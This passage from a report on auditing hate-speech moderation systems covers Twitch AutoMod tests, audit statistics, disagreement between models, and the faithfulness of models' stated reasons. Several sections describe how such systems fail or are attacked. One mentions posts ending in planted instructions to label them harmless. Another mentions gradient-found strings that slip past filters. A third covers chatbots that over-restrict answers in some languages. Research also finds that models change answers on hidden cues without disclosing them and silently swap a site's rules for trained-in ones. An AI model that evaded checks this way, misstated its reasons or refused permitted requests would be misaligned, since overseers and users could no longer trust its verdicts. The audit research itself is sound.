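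One bot posted messages in the chat, a second recorded what a viewer would see, and a third collected Twitch's notices of blocked messages, which included the reason for each block. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, most of them from four hate speech datasets, usually with AutoMod at its strictest setting.

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it caught only 6% and 7%. The team then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for it. AutoMod blocked all 110. The sentences still made the same accusations, so the slurs must have triggered the blocks.

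AutoMod also wrongly blocked many harmless messages that contained sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. These cases were deliberately difficult, and AutoMod blocked only about 2% of ToxiGen's ordinary harmless statements. Streamers who host discussions of reclaimed slurs would therefore run into this problem far more often than those who talk about games.

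The team also tested whether the conversation around a message affects AutoMod's decisions. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. The added messages had no particular connection to the hateful ones, so this is only weak evidence that context has no effect. A better test would place a remark such as "they should all go home" after a message about immigrants and then after one about football fans.

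The audit also uncovered a filter that Twitch had not documented. Some messages never appeared in the chat or in the notices of blocked messages. Most contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes these messages before they reach AutoMod. Testing a moderation API alone could not have revealed this filter, because it is part of the platform. But the researchers could see only whether a message got through, not how close a missed message had come to being blocked.

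A live platform is also harder to test openly. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, probably because they looked like fraud, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Posting hate speech broke Twitch's terms of service, though the researchers argue that a US court ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr*, protects such work. A group less sure of its legal position might not have started. The team told Twitch about its findings before publication.

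### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a service flags 8% of harmless posts about Muslims but 5% of harmless posts about Christians. If the auditor tests 100 harmless posts about each group, the expected counts are eight and five. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the auditor needs a larger sample to tell whether the gap is real.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). For two false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number of harmless posts needed in each group is approximately

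n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 harmless posts per group.

Hartmann and colleagues had between 101 and 441 harmless posts per group in ToxiGen. With 200 posts per group, an auditor could reliably detect a gap between rates such as 5% and 13%, but would probably miss one between 5% and 8%. The samples were large enough to reveal Google's treatment of statements about Jewish people. But not finding smaller gaps in ToxiGen is poor evidence that a service treats groups alike.

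Testing many groups at once requires more posts per group. Eight groups on five services make 40 comparisons, and with a 5% risk of a false gap in each, two would show one on average even if every service were fair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 40, which raises the requirement to roughly 2,200 posts per group. Swapping tests need fewer sentences because each sentence serves as its own comparison.

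A larger sample doesn't correct for wrong labels. If about 3% of the supposedly harmless posts about one group are really hateful, and the service correctly flags them, a false positive rate of 5% for that group will look like 8%. The auditor would then accuse the vendor of a bias that comes only from labeling errors in the dataset.

Querying a closed model can be cheap. Sending 1,055 posts about each of eight groups takes 8,440 requests, which would have cost less than $4 at Microsoft's 2024 price of $0.40 per thousand. Finding thousands of suitable posts and paying several people to label each one costs far more. Queries become expensive when auditors want word-by-word explanations, as with SHAP, or repeat a large audit every time a model changes.

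### Auditing with fewer queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the difference in AUC between two groups by selecting which posts to send to the closed model instead of sending them at random. The auditor starts with a large pool of labelled posts and gets the model's scores for a few of them. Software then trains two small stand-in models to roughly reproduce those scores, pushing one towards the largest gap between the groups that the scores allow and the other towards the smallest.

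The true gap should lie somewhere between the two. The software looks for the posts the stand-ins disagree on most, sends them to the closed model and retrains both stand-ins on the new answers. Each round rules out some possibilities, and the auditor can stop when the range is narrow enough.

On Civil Comments, this method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02. Ordinary sampling, balanced across groups and labels, needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. Using the stand-ins without choosing the queries took 457, so both parts of the method helped. With an error threshold of 0.05, the full method needed 80 queries and ordinary sampling needed 452.

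The researchers ran the model in that test on their own computers, not through a commercial service. They had deliberately given it a severe bias by reversing the labels on some of its training posts, which produced a gap of about 0.14. They also tested a commercial language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. There the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, though for roughly the first hundred it did worse than ordinary sampling. The real gaps in that test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so with an error of 0.02, an auditor could mistake the smallest for no gap.

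Retraining the stand-ins takes a lot of computing power, which the researchers admit conflicts with their aim of helping groups with little money. The auditor also still needs a correct label and a group for every post in the pool. The method should therefore help most with repeated checks, where the auditor already has the labelled posts and wants to know whether an earlier result still holds.

### What queries cannot show

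Error rates from an audit apply to the auditor's threshold, which may differ from the one a newspaper uses. If outsiders knew which service the newspaper used, they might infer its threshold by comparing scores with removals, but a second filter or a human moderator would make that inference unreliable.

Test sets also contain far more hate than ordinary traffic. On Civil Comments, where half the posts were hateful, about 96% of the comments Perspective flagged were hateful. If it had the same error rates on a site where only 100 in every 10,000 comments were hateful, it would flag 79 of those and 327 harmless ones, so about four in five flagged comments would be harmless. An outsider who doesn't know how much hate a site receives cannot calculate what share of its flagged comments are harmless.

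Querying a closed model gives only clues about the causes of its biases. Hartmann and colleagues used HateXplain sentences for swapping, and people had labelled 97% of those with a Muslim term as hateful. A model trained on similar data could easily learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of hate. This could plausibly explain several of the biases they found, but they could not check it without seeing the vendors' training data.

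An audit can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen posts produce no failure of a certain kind, auditors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one post in 1,000. On a platform with a million posts a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 failures daily. Random testing is also unlikely to reveal a failure caused by a hidden trigger phrase, because random posts would almost never contain the phrase. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can prove a fault is absent without further assumptions, although queries can prove that one exists.

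Finally, test results go out of date as vendors replace or retire their services. The OpenAI model in the 2024 tests dated from March 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced it with a service built on GPT-4o. The Microsoft product tested was Azure Content Moderator, while Microsoft's current documentation covers Azure AI Content Safety. Perspective closes at the end of 2026. The table of error rates above therefore describes what these companies offered in 2024, and a buyer today would need a new audit. An auditor who sends the same posts every month can see when a service changes, but not what the vendor changed.

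Cen and Alur say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same version, with the same settings, as other users' queries. A vendor that recognised an auditor's account could send that account's queries to a better model.

### What deeper access would add

An auditor with the weights could search for evasions much more efficiently. Casper and colleagues explain that gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes inside the model, can guide the search towards inputs that the model misclassifies. Auditors without the weights have to guess, or develop an attack on an open-weight model and hope that it works on the closed one. Auditors with the weights can also find nonsensical strings of characters that get past a filter and that no person would think to try.

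Access to a model's activations could help auditors find out why it scores a post as it does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nothing in its activations distinguishes conservatives from liberals, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. This test would not transfer well to hate speech, because a model has to recognise which group a post is about to judge it. An auditor could instead try to suppress the model's internal signal for "Muslim" and see whether the hate score falls. Such techniques are still imperfect, and they would not reveal the platform's threshold.

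For moderation, a vendor's documents might be more useful than the model's weights. The labelled posts would show whether those about Jewish people were mostly hateful, and the labellers' instructions might explain why a service penalises reclaimed slurs. Internal test results would show whether the vendor already knew about such problems. A record of versions would let a researcher identify which model produced an old verdict.

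Vendors worry that auditors will leak this material. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their experiments on the vendor's computers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. They point to nuclear inspectors, who examine facilities on site, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. In early 2024 they found no widely adopted norms for AI audits.

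Some developers of general language models have since begun to give outsiders more access, though for research on safety rather than hate speech. In September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported on one of Anthropic's Claude models after ten business days of access through an API that also showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on a company document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it removed nothing.

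Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team would get much deeper access, close to that of an employee. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

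The first results show how much this right matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that METR saw evidence they did not, but they cannot check its reasoning. Audits of hate speech models should have evidence removed less often, because group error rates and labelling instructions would be of little use to a competitor building a more powerful model.

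There is no agreed standard for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditors had. A platform that advertises an independent audit of its moderation model should at least say whether the auditors saw the training labels or only had a user account.

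## Why the same post gets different verdicts

An audit describes one service at one time, but verdicts on the same post can vary across models, time and channels. Two vendors' models may disagree about the post, and one service may change its verdict after an update. A model may also respond differently depending on the channel, meaning whether the text arrives through a website or an API, and from which country.

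Consistency and agreement between models are different from accuracy, which is how often verdicts match the rule. A model that never flagged anything would be perfectly consistent and would miss every hateful post. Two models that each judge 90% of posts correctly could disagree on 20% of posts if they never erred on the same one, or on none if they made all the same errors. A buyer therefore can't tell from equal accuracy figures whether two models would agree.

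Platforms sometimes have good reason to disagree about a post, because a children's game and a political forum need different rules. Different verdicts are harder to defend when two models apply the same rule, or when a site that hasn't changed its rules switches vendors and starts removing comments it used to allow.

### Seven systems, one set of sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They tested two moderation APIs (from OpenAI and the French company Mistral), four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. All seven systems dated from 2024 or earlier.

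Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and made an accusation, for example that the group was ruining the country. Most also added a call to action, ranging from protest to extermination. The researchers used the same 7,668 hateful sentences for every group, so only the group's name could cause a difference between two groups' average scores from the same system. They also wrote about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences.

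The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's API. The systems' scores for particular groups also varied widely:

| System | Hate aimed at "woke people" | Hate aimed at Christians |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral's API** | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| **Mistral Large** | 0.739 | – |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.538 | 0.642 |
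| **Perspective** | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| **OpenAI's API** | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Mistral's API scored hate aimed at Christians and at "woke" people almost alike, while OpenAI's scored hate aimed at Christians nearly twice as high. OpenAI's definition may explain the difference, since religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" is not. In general, the systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about attacks based on education, class or interests, which many policies don't protect.

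The systems' scores measure different things, so the gaps between them are hard to interpret. Perspective measures toxicity, while OpenAI's and Mistral's APIs report the model's confidence. The researchers asked the four language models for a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate hate speech, and rescaled it to 0 to 1. A middling score from GPT-4o therefore indicates moderate hate speech, while the same score from OpenAI's API indicates uncertainty.

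Fasching and Lelkes also collected yes-or-no verdicts from every system except Perspective. The vendors had not explained their cut-offs, but the researchers could infer them from the results. OpenAI's API flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above 0.629. The language models had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians from a score of around 0.4, but sentences with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6. Two platforms using the same model could therefore treat the same post differently if one acted on the model's rating and the other on its yes-or-no verdict.

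The researchers' test sentences ranged from calling a group "too sensitive" to demanding its extermination, so a system that distinguished between them should produce a wide spread of scores. The researchers nevertheless regard the wide spread from OpenAI's API as a sign of inconsistency. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's API fell within a range of 0.014, which suggests that it hardly distinguished between the sentences.

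Some of the sharpest disagreements were over slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's API gave between 0.018 and 0.142. Neither set of scores is plainly wrong, because the speaker might be reclaiming the word or sneering.

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's API and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's API scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for such sentences as false positives, although a platform might well want to remove praise for the Klan.

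Prompt wording does not seem to explain why the language models disagreed. The researchers first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. Each model's verdicts were highly consistent across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the models disagreed with one another. Melis and colleagues, however, found that the definition in a prompt does affect verdicts. The test sentences may explain the difference, since blunt template sentences leave less room for interpretation than real posts.

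Real posts also contain irony, coded language and context, so these results can't show how often the systems would disagree about a day's comments on a news site. They also don't show which system was right, because Fasching and Lelkes did not compare the scores with people's judgements. The two researchers have since begun making that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

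*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) comes closest to a repeat on newer models. It tested models that read both text and images, and gave them the written policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label as each other, and each model kept 95% to 96% of its labels when the instructions became more or less detailed. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy.

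Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave their models no definition of hate speech, so a shared written policy may remove much of the disagreement. However, the 2026 test also used different posts and models, and either change could explain the better result. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes marked disagreement between language models, but its evidence is earlier research.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

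Models can also give different verdicts when they share the same design, training data and accuracy. Gomez, Machado and colleagues fine-tuned one open-weight model 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset for *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They changed only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training posts. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a published reference model and compared the verdicts of the other 35 on four datasets.

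For 34% of the posts, at least two of the 35 versions gave different verdicts. With 16 versions of a model trained on Jigsaw's comments, the figure was 24%. The researchers call this measure arbitrariness. It counts a post even if only one version differs from the rest, so adding versions can raise the figure but not lower it.

A second measure, pairwise disagreement, is the chance that two versions picked at random disagree about a post. If a share *p* of the versions flags the post, that chance is approximately 2*p*(1 − *p*). On contested posts, the versions split on average by about 14% to 86%, which gives a 24% chance of disagreement (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Contested posts made up 34% of the total, so two random versions disagreed on roughly 8% of all posts (0.34 × 0.24).

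Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip a coin in a third of their cases. The comparison overstates the role of chance, because about six in seven versions agreed on a typical contested post, though 8% is still about one post in twelve.

These verdicts are arbitrary because the seed has nothing to do with the post or the rule. If two platforms disagree about a post because only one protects refugees, each can give the user a reason. Neither the post nor the rule provides a reason when a post is removed because an engineer trained the model with one seed rather than another, and a different version would have left it up with no loss of overall accuracy. Gomez and colleagues consider the randomness itself wrong, regardless of how many posts it affects.

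Detecting this variation in verdicts requires comparing how several versions of a model judge the same post, so studying a single version is not enough, even with access to its weights. A vendor could measure the variation by retraining its model a few times, but customers of a closed model cannot.

The versions disagreed more often about posts that had divided human labellers, but they also disagreed about some posts on which the labellers were unanimous. Contested posts made up a larger share of anti-LGBTQ posts (about 35%) than of posts attacking women or men (about 30%).

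These classifiers were small and not very accurate. The reference model classified 83% of ToxiGen posts correctly, but only 58% to 68% of posts from the other three datasets. Better models would probably disagree less, although even on ToxiGen the versions disagreed on 29% of posts. A platform could combine the verdicts of several versions by majority vote, which would make most verdicts depend less on one seed, but it would have to run every version on every post.

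### How Perspective changed

Perspective is the best-documented case of a service whose verdicts changed over time. Jigsaw launched the free service in 2017 and eventually extended it to 18 languages. In 2020, researchers used its scores to build RealToxicityPrompts, a test set of 100,000 passages, with 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. About half of the passages labeled toxic later lost that label.

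In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) scored the same passages again in February 2023. The top quarter of the score range then contained about 5,000 passages, and the bottom quarter nearly 49,000. A site that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would have removed half of these passages in 2020 but only a quarter in 2023.

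Retraining also changed the results of research that relied on Perspective. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, used it to measure how toxic the models' output was. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing texts from 37 models. The scores of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

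Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. People invent new slurs and codes, and a model whose scores never changed would miss more and more of them. The lower scores may have been more accurate, but customers had little chance to find out, because Jigsaw announced updates in an online group and warned that it could not cover all of them.

When Perspective closes at the end of 2026, its old scores will become impossible to reproduce. If a site used Perspective to remove a comment in 2024 and the commenter complains after that, the site won't be able to check the score. Jigsaw said it would take no new usage requests after February, and that it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

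Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labelling guidelines. They point out that Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down.

### Version pinning and fixed test sets

Version pinning prevents silent changes to a model. The vendor gives each version a permanent name, and the customer includes that name in every request, so the model changes only when the customer chooses a new version. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service because customers reach it through the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Fasching and Lelkes used this name, so anyone repeating their test may reach a different model.

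However, a pinned model keeps its faults. Unless the platform stores the model on its own computers, it can use it only until the vendor withdraws it. A platform that moderates with a general language model also has to pin the prompt.

A fixed test set reveals changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore the older entries too.

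A news site could check whether its moderation service's verdicts change over time by sending it the same 500 old comments every week, using comments that editors have already labelled under the site's own rules. Suppose 20 verdicts change after an update, 15 from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The service has changed 4% of its verdicts, and its accuracy has fallen by two percentage points. The site could count the changed verdicts without the editors' labels, but it needs them to measure the fall in accuracy.

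The set should include comments that score close to the threshold, because a small update will affect those first. The site should also keep the comments private so that no vendor trains on them.

### Websites, countries and languages

In two studies, one research team tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how and where people reach it. The team examined chatbots' answers to sensitive questions and statements, not decisions about posts on a platform. "Moderation" here means that the chatbot refused, dodged or softened its answer.

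In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025, once through each company's chat website and once through its API. They had GPT-4o compare each model's two answers to each statement. It rated the website's answer as more restrictive in 18 cases for each company, and the API's as more restrictive in nine cases for Google and 13 for OpenAI.

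The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the websites are consistently stricter. Two of the researchers compared the answers themselves and judged Google's website stricter in six cases and its API stricter in four; for OpenAI, the figures were three and one. A separate classifier found more restricted answers from Google's API than from its website. For hate speech, the paper reports either no gap or a stricter API. The team put each statement to each channel only once, and chatbots vary their answers between attempts, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

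For the larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They prompted the models in 13 languages, using internet connections in 12 countries. When prompted in Zulu, the models restricted 34% of their answers, compared with 28% in German and 22% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that models are overcautious in Zulu because their training data contains little of it, but did not test this.

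Connections from Russia had the highest rate of restricted answers, 33% against an average of 30%. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, so the Russian figure comes from a different mix of models. Comparing one model's answers across countries avoids this problem. On statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted more than 50% of its answers to connections from India, about 35% to those from Germany and 29% to those from Brazil. The paper's abstract and body contradict each other on whether DeepSeek's model is stricter online or on a local computer.

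None of this shows that platforms remove more posts in Zulu, because a model might refuse to discuss a subject and still classify posts about it well. On classification itself, Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere. A platform that operates in several languages should therefore measure its error rates separately in each.

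### When every platform makes the same mistake

The opposite worry is that verdicts will become too consistent. If most platforms rent or adapt the same few models, a post that one model misjudges could get the same wrong verdict everywhere. Wisniak calls this "algorithmic monoculture". Her example is content about Palestine, which has been disproportionately labeled as terrorist content. Unless each platform corrects that bias when it adapts a model, the bias will spread to all of them.

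According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed theoretically in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because the organisations all fail on the same cases.

Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts, and someone publishes the same harmless post on all five. If the platforms' errors are independent, the chance that at least one removes it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that all five remove it is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If all five use the same model and threshold, both chances are 5%. The expected number of wrongful removals is 0.25 in either case, but a shared model affects fewer people, who then can't publish the post on any of the five platforms.

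*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which discusses hiring, lending and criminal justice, questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also argues that concern for people's control over their own outcomes counts both for and against monoculture. The worry about monoculture seems stronger for moderation, because people post repeatedly and the errors are not spread evenly. Someone who often uses a reclaimed slur could have posts removed repeatedly on every site that shares the model. A harasser who finds an insult that the model misses could use it on all of those sites.

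Two models can disagree about some posts and make the same mistakes on others. If each misjudges 20% of posts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4% of posts and they will disagree about 32%. If they learned from similar data, they might instead both be wrong about 12% of posts, with each alone wrong about another 8%. They would still disagree about 16% of posts, but they would share three times as many errors as they would by chance.

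The services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 may fit this pattern. They differed widely in how often they flagged harmless news comments, yet the four with usable results on ToxiGen all missed more than a third of its hateful statements. The published rates don't show whether they missed the same statements. Outsiders also can't tell how many platforms share a model. Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use.

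If every platform adopted the same model, the disagreement between vendors would end, but every platform would make that model's errors. Wisniak advises platforms to use several models, and Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining them. A platform could, for example, have two vendors' models judge every post and send the posts they disagree on to a human moderator. With the two overlapping models described above, moderators would review 16% of posts but would never see the 12% that both models got wrong, because the models would agree on those.

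## Whether a model's stated reason is its real reason

When two language models disagree about a post, each can write a fluent reason for its verdict, whereas older classifiers returned only a score. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long threads for human reviewers and draft explanations for users who appeal. If the models' stated reasons were accurate, they would solve much of the black-box problem without anyone having to inspect the weights.

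Suppose a model sees the comment about the cashiers alongside the news story, removes the comment, and writes that it accuses Muslim employees of theft, an accusation the site's policy bans. This reason is plausible if it sounds right to a reader. It justifies the removal if the policy and the comment support it, whoever made the decision. It is faithful only if the accusation led the model to its verdict. If the model would have removed any sarcastic comment under a story about Muslims, the stated reason is still plausible and still justifies the removal, but it is unfaithful. In that case, "I removed this because the story mentions Muslims" would be a faithful reason, though it would not justify the removal. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

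### From a written policy to a verdict

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff rewrite a written policy as a prompt, which gives a model instructions and sometimes examples of posts that do and don't break the policy. Staff cannot look inside the model to see whether the instructions conveyed what the policy meant, so they compare the model's verdicts with people's labels.

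The Spotify researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 2,115 playlist requests, using several versions of the same policy. A version with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing had almost the same average accuracy, 78.9% and 79.0%, but led to different verdicts on some requests. In those cases, a reason that cites only the policy omits part of the cause. The 2026 test with Bluesky's policy suggests that newer models may be steadier.

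Palla and colleagues point out that when a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or a combination of the two. They suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model built for this kind of moderation, in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content and produces a conclusion and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A news site would enter its hate speech policy and the comment, ideally with the story attached. The model would return reasoning that applies the policy to the comment, followed by a label, and the site would decide what to do with them.

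OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two sizes with other OpenAI models, including Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based them:

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-120b** | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-20b** | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
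| **Safety Reasoner** | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| **GPT-5 Thinking** | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how often the model is right on a single policy, because OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every one. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only about 48% of the time if its errors were independent. F1, the measure in the other two columns, combines precision with the share of harmful texts that the model catches. None of these figures measures whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

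OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard has two main limitations. It can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, and it is slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines.

The technical report says that OpenAI did not directly train the chains of thought to look a certain way, and that they can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The announcement, however, invites developers to read the reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. A site that copied this reasoning into a removal notice could cite a rule that isn't in its policy.

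### Instructions that outrank the policy

A platform's policy is often only one of several sets of instructions a model receives. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls this arrangement a prompt stack. The model's developer sets the top layer, businesses that build on the model add theirs below it, and the user's request comes last. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher layer. Most developers keep their own layer confidential.

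Suppose a site bans attacks on believers but allows criticism of religious doctrine, and the vendor has given the model hidden instructions to treat all hostile remarks about religion as unsafe. A reader writes, "The doctrine of hell is cruel nonsense." The model flags the comment and cites the site's ban on attacking believers. The site's editors would probably blame their own wording and rewrite the policy, which would not help because the hidden instructions would still apply.

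OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow the same order of layers. A site that runs the model on its own computers writes all of them, but if a site reaches it through a hosting company, the host's instructions may take priority over the site's. The model doesn't always follow the order. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model output a phrase that the top layer had forbidden unless a secret condition was met. The larger model passed 72.8% of these tests and the smaller one 51.2%. The tests covered chat, a use OpenAI advises against, but posts are also written by users, so a harasser could end a post with an instruction to label it harmless.

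*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to moderation. A platform that puts its policy in a prompt is adding one instruction to a stack whose other layers may conflict with it, so its rules are less firm than they appear. The paper recommends that platforms test how the whole stack affects verdicts and use language models only to assist human decisions.

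Their paper contains no new experiment and relies on the review in *Prompt Governance?*, which covered 287 papers and found conflicting results. Some found that stating values in a prompt reduced unsafe outputs, while others found that models followed built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined ones. This supports the claim that a written policy doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, just as a handbook doesn't guarantee what human moderators will do. A platform still has to measure how often the model departs from the policy.

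A model's training can also override its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that every safety-trained model it tested sometimes departed from its task without saying so when the text was unsafe or socially sensitive. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this worse, because the models produced more elaborate rationalisations. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean sticking to the task rather than giving a true reason, but a moderation model that silently replaced a site's rule with one from its training would probably fail at both.

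### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reason

Researchers usually can't compare a model's stated reason with its real one, because the real one may be too complex to work out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes an indirect test that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers add a cue to the prompt that is likely to change the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the answers of the models of the time, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

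In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more trustworthy.

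Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. He first asked each question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a model as influenced only if it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The hint appeared in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. It appeared least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

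These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its earlier result, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. In all of these studies, models often left out something that changed their answer, but a platform can't learn from them how often its own moderation model does so.

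Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer a user would see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but the answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short, since the prompt asked the model to select one option. Either way, a platform that saves only the final explanation could lose the most informative part of the record.

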